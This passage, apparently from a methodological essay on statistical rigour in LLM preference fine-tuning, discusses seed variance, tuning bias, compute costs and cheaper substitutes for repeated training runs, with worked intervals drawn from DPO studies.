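Li trained each of the 20 losses with five seeds but only one group of settings. Tuning all the losses would have multiplied the number of runs by the number of settings tried. Mahadik and colleagues instead tried between 9 and 18 combinations of learning rate and $\beta$ for each model and dataset, 142 in all, but trained each combination once, always with the same seed. Their results over 25 seeds come from repeating a simulation of the search for good settings, not from repeating the training.

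Their results show why somebody might prefer to spend the money on tuning. They rated the models on the Elo scale, which converts a difference in rating into a probability of winning. Among 16 combinations of settings tested at 4 billion weights, the best model was about 295 points above the worst, which corresponds to winning 84.5% of comparisons. DPO's gain over the supervised model was only 176 points, or a 73.3% chance of winning. The worst combinations scored below the supervised model, so a poor choice of settings could cancel the benefit of DPO.

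Run-to-run variation is unlikely to explain the 295-point gap. Among 16 equally good runs, the highest and lowest scores differ by about 3.5 standard deviations on average, so a gap that large would require a standard deviation of about 84 Elo points, enough to move a win rate from 50% to 62%. But variation between runs could easily determine which of several good combinations ranks first. The answers and judgements behind the Elo ratings are also random samples, so the order could change even without retraining.

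Running more seeds can't correct for poor settings. If a method performs badly at its default learning rate, five runs estimate that bad performance more precisely than one would. Li's intervals therefore apply to each loss at its published defaults, and tuning could change the ranking.

Tuning without repeats causes a different problem, especially when one method is tuned more than the other. The best of 16 equally good runs scores about 1.8 standard deviations above their average. If a researcher tries 16 settings for a new method and runs an equally good baseline once, the new method will lead by that much on average by luck alone. With a standard deviation of 2.2 points, the median among Li's losses, the lead would be 3.9 points. Giving both methods the same number of trials removes most of this bias, and retraining with the chosen settings and new seeds removes it from the final scores.

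A laboratory can make room for those runs by stopping weak candidates early. Mahadik and colleagues compared the ranking of settings after about 30% of training with the final ranking. The rank correlation was 0.85 to 0.90 for the three smaller Qwen3 models, 0.76 at 8 billion weights and 0.63 at 14 billion. Suppose a laboratory can afford 16 full runs. It could instead spend them as follows:

1. Train 16 settings for 30% of the usual time, at the cost of 4.8 full runs.
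2. Finish the best four, at the cost of 2.8 more.
3. Use the remaining 8.4 to train the winning setting eight more times with new seeds.

The correlations probably make early stopping look slightly better than it is. The early and final scores come from the same run, so a lucky order of the data could raise both.

Tuning on a smaller model would take even less compute, but it can select very poor settings. The best settings at 1.7 billion weights were the worst of the nine shared combinations at 4 billion, whereas the combination that led after 30% of training at 4 billion also finished best. Each combination was run only once, so it is unclear how much of the disagreement between sizes comes from the seed. Tuning at the intended size is safer, but it makes the search more expensive for large models, whose repeated runs already cost the most.

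### The case for single runs

Researchers who train each model once can defend the practice while accepting that seeds matter. They argue that running another seed repeats an experiment they have already done, while the same money could pay for one that answers a new question.

A result for small models may not hold for larger ones. In Li's study, SimPO was the worst of the five methods that train on fixed data when the model had 1.5 billion weights, and the best when it had 7 billion. Even a precise comparison of methods on small models could therefore lead somebody to choose the wrong method for a large one. Li recommends testing methods at the model size people will use.

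Experiments at several model sizes still need repeated seeds. At 7 billion weights, SimPO scored 85.8% and DPO 83.9%, but this 1.9-point gap is effectively based on one run of each. Four more runs of each method would have taken 46 GPU-hours in total and cost $138. SimPO's lead over supervised fine-tuning is much larger, at 9.4 points, so the reversal between those two methods is less likely to be due to the choice of seed.

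Breadth is another reason to prefer single runs. Wan, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *dFlowGRPO*, developed a reinforcement learning method for a model that generates images and answers questions about them. They used their computing time to test several kinds of reward, a second model, other training methods and many benchmarks, and they also report an evaluation across random seeds. One of their experiments varied how many random samples the method draws to estimate a quantity in its loss:

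| Samples | Training steps | Final reward | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 2,300 | 22.50 | 236 |
| 1 | 4,100 | 22.47 | 305 |

Each of these runs used at least about as much computing time as Li's whole study. Training five models with each setting would take about 2,700 GPU-hours, or $8,100. The run with 24 samples reached the same reward in just over half as many steps as the other. With only one run per setting, a gap that large is more convincing than a 2-point lead on a test.

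DPO researchers can't make the same argument about compute, because DPO trains on stored answers, while reinforcement learning has to generate new ones throughout training. For a model with 1.5 billion weights, each run took 2.8 GPU-hours with Li's main reinforcement learning method and 0.33 with DPO.

An experimenter can also pool information from single runs by planning them as a group. Mahadik and colleagues fitted a smooth curved surface to the scores as a function of learning rate and $\beta$, so every run helps to locate the best region even though no combination appears twice. The surface has six parameters, so 18 runs at one model size leave 12 degrees of freedom for estimating the scatter of individual scores around it. This scatter includes any real bumps that the surface is too smooth to fit, so it tends to overestimate the variation between seeds. Nine runs leave only three degrees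 of freedom, which is too few for a useful estimate.

Developers of a released model have a simpler reason to try new settings, because they need one good model and a run with different settings may produce a better one. Mahadik and colleagues cite Tulu 3, an openly documented family of models, as an example of developers tuning settings for particular models and data. The Olmo 3 developers repeated their evaluations, which costs far less than repeating the training. Both are reasonable ways to choose a model to release, but neither shows how reliably the training method would work for somebody else.

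Single runs are hardest to justify when a paper's main claim is a small average difference between two methods. Adding benchmarks won't settle such a claim, because all the scores come from the same two models and a lucky run may do well on many benchmarks at once. Using larger models won't settle it either, unless the experimenter trains enough of them for a consistent pattern to appear.

### When cost is a real barrier

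Pretraining, in which a model first learns from a huge collection of text, is the clearest example of training that most groups cannot afford to repeat. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained language models of eight sizes on two versions of the same data. The largest had 12 billion weights, and each model was trained on about 300 billion tokens. At the idealised speed used above, one run of the largest would take 15,000 GPU-hours, and 25 runs with different seeds would cost $1.1 million. The actual cost would have been higher because the researchers used older, slower processors.

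One DPO run on the same 12-billion-weight model with 300,000 pairs would take about 24 GPU-hours at that speed, so 25 seeds would cost about $1,800. Pretraining costs about 600 times as much because it uses far more tokens. But every DPO run can start from the same pretrained weights, so the expense of pretraining is no reason to avoid repeating DPO.

Biderman and colleagues used a similar shortcut in pretraining. To test whether changing masculine pronouns to feminine ones would reduce gender bias, they took saved versions of four of the models and repeated only the last 7% of training with the altered text. For one of the four, they also repeated the last 21%.

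Cost is rarely a barrier for small models. According to the earlier power calculation, detecting a 1-point improvement in any of Li's losses would take about 3,100 runs, after correcting for the number of comparisons. At Li's average costs, training and evaluating that many models would take about 1,700 GPU-hours, or $5,200. That is seven times what Li spent, but about a seventh of what Mahadik and colleagues spent.

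For a group that already has the compute for a large search at 14 billion weights, whether to repeat runs is mostly a question of priorities. Mahadik and colleagues could have trained the best combination four more times at each of the five Qwen3 sizes for about 1,700 GPU-hours. This would have added 14% to their total GPU-hours, not counting evaluation, and given the first estimates of how much DPO scores vary between runs at sizes from 0.6 to 14 billion weights. At 14 billion weights, they used about 1,300 GPU-hours on eight combinations beyond the nine they trained at every size.

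A university group may have neither the $29,000 needed for ten DPO runs on a 70-billion-weight model nor 16 connected processors for the time they take. A company that pretrained such a model on 10 trillion tokens would have used at least 2.9 million GPU-hours, and ten DPO runs would add about 0.3% to that. The company would have to decide whether to use its processors for repeats or for other experiments.

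The cost depends on the size of the difference to be detected as well as the size of the model. With a spread as large as in Li's five DPO runs, detecting a 1-point difference would take 82 runs per arm, which would cost roughly $470,000 for a model with 70 billion weights. Few laboratories would pay that to choose between two loss functions, and for most users a 1-point gain would not be worth it.

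The cost also depends on the kind of interval. At 70 billion weights, an interval around one trained model takes about 16 GPU-hours of evaluation. An interval around the procedure's average would take five runs, or about 4,800 GPU-hours, and retraining on 20 resampled datasets would take about 19,000 GPU-hours, or $58,000.

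## Whether cheaper estimates can replace repeated runs

A group with the budget for only one run of a large model still needs to know how much the score might change on another run. The sandwich formula needs no retraining, but it is unreliable for large networks, and bootstrapping the preference data requires more runs. The remaining option is to estimate the spread in a setting that takes less compute, such as a smaller model, and assume that the large model's scores would vary by the same amount.

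### Variation among the last checkpoints

Training programs usually save checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights at intervals during a run. Scoring the last few takes only evaluation time. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, define the noise of a test as the standard deviation of these scores divided by their mean:

$$\text{noise} = \frac{1}{\bar m}\sqrt{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(m_i-\bar m)^2}$$

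Here $m_i$ is the score of the $i$-th of the last $n$ checkpoints and $\bar m$ is their mean. Suppose the last five checkpoints of a DPO run score 49.0, 49.6, 48.8, 49.3 and 49.3 (invented figures). Their mean is 49.2 and their standard deviation is 0.31 points, so the noise is 0.6% of the mean. To build an interval, the experimenter would use 0.31 points as the run-to-run standard deviation.

This assumes that scores vary as much between separate runs as between late checkpoints of one run. Heineman and colleagues tested a weaker claim in pretraining, that the two kinds of variation are linearly related across tests. They trained 20 models with about a billion parameters each, ten with different starting weights and ten with different data orders. Across many tests, the variation between checkpoints had an $R^2$ of 0.82 with the variation due to starting weights and 0.86 with the variation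 due to data order. An $R^2$ of 1 would mean that a straight line predicts one quantity exactly from the other.

Tests whose scores vary more between checkpoints also tend to vary more between runs. This is enough for choosing a reliable test, which was the purpose of the study, but it doesn't show that the two kinds of variation are equal in size. If every test varied three times as much between runs as between checkpoints, $R^2$ would be 1, but an interval based on checkpoints would be a third of the correct width. The comparison also averaged each run's last checkpoints before measuring the spread between runs, which removed most of the checkpoint noise from that spread, whereas a single final score includes both kinds of variation.

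Most DPO runs lower the learning rate towards zero as they finish, which adds another difficulty. Li used a cosine schedule, in which the learning rate follows half a cosine wave down from its peak. If it ends at zero, the learning rate averages 0.8% of the peak over the last tenth of the decline. The weights then hardly change between the last checkpoints, so the checkpoints' scores may agree closely even if another seed would have led to a very different model.

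*Large Diffusion Models Need More Than EMA* (2026) measured how much the weights of diffusion models, which are mostly used to generate images, varied over 20 consecutive checkpoints late in training. The weights varied much less after cosine decay than at a constant learning rate. The study did not measure scores, but models with nearly identical weights usually score alike.

Lowering the learning rate may reduce the variation between runs too. In *Straight to Zero* (2025), small language models pretrained with five seeds per setting had almost the same final loss across seeds, except at a constant, very high learning rate, where some runs never fully recovered from sudden jumps in the loss. Both kinds of variation may therefore shrink as the learning rate falls, but not necessarily by the same factor.

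Using earlier checkpoints avoids the tiny learning rate, but the model is still improving, so the formula's noise estimate includes that improvement. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, saved a checkpoint every 25 steps in 75 supervised runs. The median gap between a run's best and worst checkpoints was 3.5 points. Ten independent scores with a standard deviation of 1.1 points would have a gap of about that size, but part of the observed gap may come from learning rather than noise.

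DPO runs are also short. Heineman and colleagues took late checkpoints from the OLMo 2 models 1,000 updates apart, whereas an entire DPO run by Mahadik and colleagues had 2,031 updates. The method needs many checkpoints as well as wide spacing between them. For a 7-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, the standard deviation of five checkpoints was within 20% of the value from 30 checkpoints in only 49% of trials. With 20 checkpoints, this rose to 99% of trials, although that overstates the method's accuracy because the 20 came from the same 30.

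To test the assumption, an experimenter can repeat DPO on a small model with the intended learning-rate schedule, then compare the standard deviation between runs with the standard deviation between late checkpoints. If the standard deviation between runs is consistently three times as large, the experimenter can estimate it for the large model by multiplying that model's standard deviation between checkpoints by three. This correction works only if the ratio is the same for both model sizes.

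### The standard deviation from smaller models

A more direct approach is to train a small model several times and use its run-to-run standard deviation for the large one. *LayerRoPE* (2026), a pretraining study, used three seeds per method at 58 and 134 million weights, and the standard deviation in loss was at most 0.016. Its largest models have 1.34 billion weights, so applying this figure to them assumes that the spread stays the same over a tenfold increase in size.

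Li suggests that the spread of DPO scores may grow with model size, based on reported standard deviations of 0.61 points across three runs at 1.5 billion parameters and 2.01 points across two runs at 3 billion. Dividing by $K-1$ instead of $K$, where $K$ is the number of runs, gives standard deviations of 0.75 and 2.84. The variances are then 0.556 and 8.08, a ratio of 14.5.

If the true spreads were equal, the variance ratio would exceed 18.5 in 5% of such experiments, so the observed ratio of 14.5 is not significant at the 5% level. The p-value is 0.06, or 0.12 if the experimenter had not predicted which model size would vary more. The 95% interval for the ratio of the true standard deviations runs from 0.6 to 108, so the larger model could vary less than the smaller one or far more.

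The difference in spread between the two models nearly disappears if the smaller model's spread is estimated from the five DPO runs in Li's comparison of 20 losses. Those runs had a standard deviation of 2.27 points. The larger model's standard deviation is only 1.25 times that, and the p-value for the difference is about 0.28.

Studies of GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, don't show the spread growing with model size either. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) reports a standard deviation over three seeds of 0.46 points at 1.5 billion weights and 0.44 at 7 billion. *QLPO* (2026) reports 0.7 points at 3 billion and 0.5 at 7 billion, but for two different base models. Both studies average over several tests, which reduces the spread, and three seeds per size are too few to show that it is constant. When two standard deviations, each estimated from three runs, are equal,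 the ratio of the true values could be anywhere from about one sixth to six.

Checkpoint noise in pretraining suggests that the effect of size depends on the test. Heineman and colleagues report the following values for OLMo 2 models, as percentages of the mean score:

| Test | 1.5 billion weights | 7 billion | 13 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 15.3 | 5.3 | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| MMLU | 1.0 | 2.3 | 0.6 | 1.2 |

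Noise on GSM8K falls steadily, though partly because larger models have higher scores to divide by. Noise on MMLU shows no clear trend.

An experimenter who estimates a larger model's standard deviation from a smaller model's also has to choose how to scale it. At 1.5 billion weights, DPO averaged 49.8% with a standard deviation of 2.27 points, and at 7 billion it scored 83.9%. The estimate for the larger model is 2.27 points if the standard deviation is constant in points, 3.8 if it is a constant share of the mean, and 1.7 if it scales with $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which reflects that scores near 100% have less room to vary. The evidence does not favour any of these choices.

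Size can also change which method is best. Li's ranking on GSM8K was very different at the largest size:

| Method | 1.5 billion weights | 7 billion weights | 7 billion, other answer formats allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 54.36 | 76.42 | 80.29 |
| IPO | 52.24 | 81.35 | 83.09 |
| KTO | 51.15 | 80.21 | 82.49 |
| DPO | 49.08 | 83.85 | 84.99 |
| SimPO | 38.67 | 85.82 | 80.97 |

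Li calls this a complete reversal, although IPO stays ahead of KTO. Each score at 1.5 billion weights is the average of three runs with working seeds. The scores at 7 billion have no genuine repeats, because those runs came before the seed fix. The reversal also depends on the scoring rule. When other answer formats count, SimPO falls from first to fourth and leads supervised fine-tuning by only 0.7 points.

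Mahadik and colleagues found a similar change when they ranked nine combinations of DPO settings by the quality of the models' chat answers. The rankings correlated at 0.48 to 0.82 among models with 4 to 14 billion weights, and at 0.70 between models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion. Every correlation between a smaller and a larger model was negative. Each combination had only one seed, so part of the disagreement may be chance. But if size can change which method or setting works best, it may also change which one varies most. A spread measured on a small model could then be wrong for a large one, even if it was measured separately for each method.

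Whether a small model's standard deviation holds for a larger model is easiest to test between two sizes that can both be run many times. Detecting a doubling of the standard deviation with 80% power takes about 18 runs at each size. A check at the intended size is more relevant but rarely has enough runs. Even if the small model's standard deviation is known exactly, two runs of the large model would reveal a doubling only a third of the time, and five runs two thirds of the time. A group that can do five runs of the large model can estimate its standard deviation directly and no longer needs the small model's estimate.

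### Repeating only adapter training

An experimenter who has trained all the weights of a large model once can repeat the training with adapters, which need much less memory, while keeping the model size, data and test the same. The repeats measure how much scores vary with the data order and the adapter's starting values. The experimenter then assumes that scores from full training vary by the same amount.

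Adapter runs could vary more or less than full training runs. One of an adapter's two matrices usually starts at zero and the other at random values, so the model's answers are unchanged at first, but the random matrix determines how the first updates can change them. Full training from fixed weights doesn't have this source of variation. But an adapter also limits how far the model can change, which may keep the runs closer together.

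Li compared adapter training with full training at 3 billion weights and found little difference in scores. The gap was 0.31 points for supervised fine-tuning, 1.56 for DPO and zero for SimPO. Apart from two fully trained DPO models, each score came from one run, so the comparison gives almost no information about the spread between runs. The comparison is also Li's main evidence that adapters did not cause the change in ranking at 7 billion weights, where there were no fully trained models to compare.

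In the Greek study, Kirouane and Petrocheilos used the spread of their three adapter runs to judge the differences among their other models. How much the seed mattered depended on what they measured:

| | First seed | Second seed | Third seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 76.2% | 68.7% | 76.4% |
| Score on logic questions | 56.2% | 35.6% | 54.0% |
| Answers without the requested final line | 10% | 41% | 3% |
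| Greek share of the written reasoning | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A standard deviation for accuracy would have been useless for judging whether a model reasons in Greek. Experimenters should therefore calculate a separate standard deviation for each score they report.

Repeated adapter runs that start from one supervised model also leave out variation from the supervised stage, which may differ in size from the variation in DPO. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) compares several sequences of training stages with three seeds each, and reports that DPO generally made results less sensitive to the seed. A spread estimated from supervised runs, like those in the Greek study, could therefore be too wide for DPO.

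To check whether adapter runs can replace full runs, the experimenter can repeat both on a smaller model. Detecting a doubling of the standard deviation again takes about 18 runs of each.

### Pooling the standard deviation across arms

When an experiment has several arms with a few runs each, the experimenter can combine their spreads into one estimate:

$$s_p = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_j (K_j-1)\,s_j^2}{\sum_j (K_j-1)}}$$

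Here $K_j$ is the number of runs in arm $j$ and $s_j$ is their standard deviation. The denominator is the number of degrees of freedom, which determines the t multiplier. If every arm has the same number of runs, $s_p$ is the square root of the average variance.

*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* pools standard deviations in this way over eleven mixtures of training data, with three seeds for each, which gives 22 degrees of freedom. If all eleven mixtures have the same true spread, that spread lies between 0.77 and 1.42 times the pooled estimate with 95% confidence. For a single mixture with three seeds, the range would be 0.52 to 6.3 times that mixture's own estimate.

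The gain from pooling depends on the losses having similar spreads. Li's 20 losses, with five runs each, give a pooled standard deviation of 2.58 points. AlphaPO and BetaDPO account for a third of the total variance, and without them the pooled value falls to 2.21. The 2.58 figure may be about four times too large for ORPO, whose standard deviation was 0.60, and half the true value for AlphaPO, whose standard deviation was 5.13.

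Bartlett's test often misses real differences in spread when each arm has few runs. Li retrained five methods with three seeds each. Their standard deviations range from 0.27 to 2.18 points, an eightfold difference, but the test gives a p-value of 0.11. Plotting every score helps show whether one arm or one failed run dominates the pool. Arms with known reasons for instability, such as a diverging loss, should have their own estimate.

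### An interval for one expensive run

A pooled standard deviation can provide an interval even for an arm with one run. Take Li's DPO model with 7 billion weights, which scored 83.85%, and the five methods with three working seeds each at 1.5 billion:

1. The squared deviations of the 15 scores from their own methods' averages sum to 21.2.
2. Dividing by the 10 degrees of freedom gives a variance of 2.12 and a standard deviation of 1.46 points.
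3. The t multiplier for 10 degrees of freedom is 2.23, so the half-width is 2.23 × 1.46 = 3.2 points.

The 95% interval for DPO's average score at 7 billion weights is 80.6% to 87.1%. The interval covers variation between runs on the same test problems and assumes the large adapter run varies as much as the fully trained small models did.

If the large model's true standard deviation is twice the assumed value, or 2.9 points, the interval should be plus or minus 6.5 points, from 77.4% to 90.3%. Intervals from the original calculation would then contain the true average only about 71% of the time, and there would be no way to detect the mistake from the single score.

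The effect on comparisons can be more serious. For two single runs, the half-width is larger by a factor of $\sqrt2$, or 4.6 points in all:

| Comparison at 7 billion weights | Lead | Interval with a spread of 1.46 | Interval with twice the spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO over supervised fine-tuning | 9.4 | 4.8 to 14.0 | 0.2 to 18.6 |
| DPO over supervised fine-tuning | 7.4 | 2.8 to 12.0 | −1.8 to 16.6 |
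| SimPO over DPO | 2.0 | −2.6 to 6.6 | −7.2 to 11.2 |

DPO's lead over supervised fine-tuning is significant with the borrowed spread, but it would stop being significant if the true spread were 1.6 times as large. For SimPO's lead over supervised fine-tuning, the true spread would have to be 2.05 times as large. Publishing this multiple alongside the interval lets readers judge whether an error that large in the borrowed spread is plausible.

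Pooling is plausible here, but the estimate depends on which runs are pooled. Using Li's 20 losses instead of the five retrained methods would raise the standard deviation to 2.58 points, 1.8 times the value used above, even though both sets of runs used the same small model and test. The interval for DPO's lead over supervised fine-tuning would then be 0.2 to 14.7 points.

### Repeating only the main comparison

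A paper may have dozens of arms but only one central claim. An experimenter can repeat the two arms behind that claim and run the others once. Zhao and colleagues did this in their activation study.

The main comparison then has an ordinary t-interval, computed from the spread of its own runs. Any interval for the other arms still relies on the assumption that they vary as much as the repeated ones. Running a few of the other arms a second time, especially those expected to be least stable, would provide a rough check of that assumption.

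When two methods share seeds, the spread of their scores may be a poor guide to the spread of the gain. *The Illusion of Diversity* compares GRPO with a new method, VEPO, using three shared seeds. For a model with 1.5 billion weights, VEPO's gains over GRPO were 2.1, 2.4 and 2.1 points, with a standard deviation of 0.17. The standard deviations of the two methods' scores were 0.46 and 0.60. If the scores were independent, the gain would have a standard deviation of 0.76, more than four times the observed value. Three pairs can't establish how strongly the scores are correlated, but an experimenter who plans to apply the spread from one experiment to gains in another should record the spread of the gains.

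The experimenter should choose the main comparison before seeing any scores. If they choose it afterwards, the winning run was probably lucky, as in a search for good settings, so they should leave it out of the average and use only the new runs.

Chang and colleagues took a similar precaution in their study of checkpoints. After analysing existing runs, they froze their methods, trained 12 new models on a different kind of task, and chose the checkpoints before looking at the test scores. The new runs could therefore test the earlier findings without favouring the result that had looked best.

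The table compares the substitutes. None of them covers variation in the preference data unless the experimenter also draws new pairs.

| Substitute | Runs needed | Variation covered | Main way of failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last checkpoints of one run | No extra runs | Movement of the score late in that run | The learning rate is near zero, so the estimate is too small |
| Spread from smaller models | At least five small runs, or about 18 at each of two sizes to detect a doubling | Seed effects at the small size | The spread changes with model size |
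| Adapter repeats | About five adapter runs of the large model | Data order and adapter starting values | Full training varies by a different amount |
| Spread pooled across arms | Two or more runs in each of several arms | Average seed effect over those arms | One unstable arm dominates, or the expensive arm varies more than the pool |
| Repeats of the main comparison only | About five runs of each of two arms | Seed effects in those two arms | The other arms vary more, or the experimenter chose the comparison after seeing the scores |
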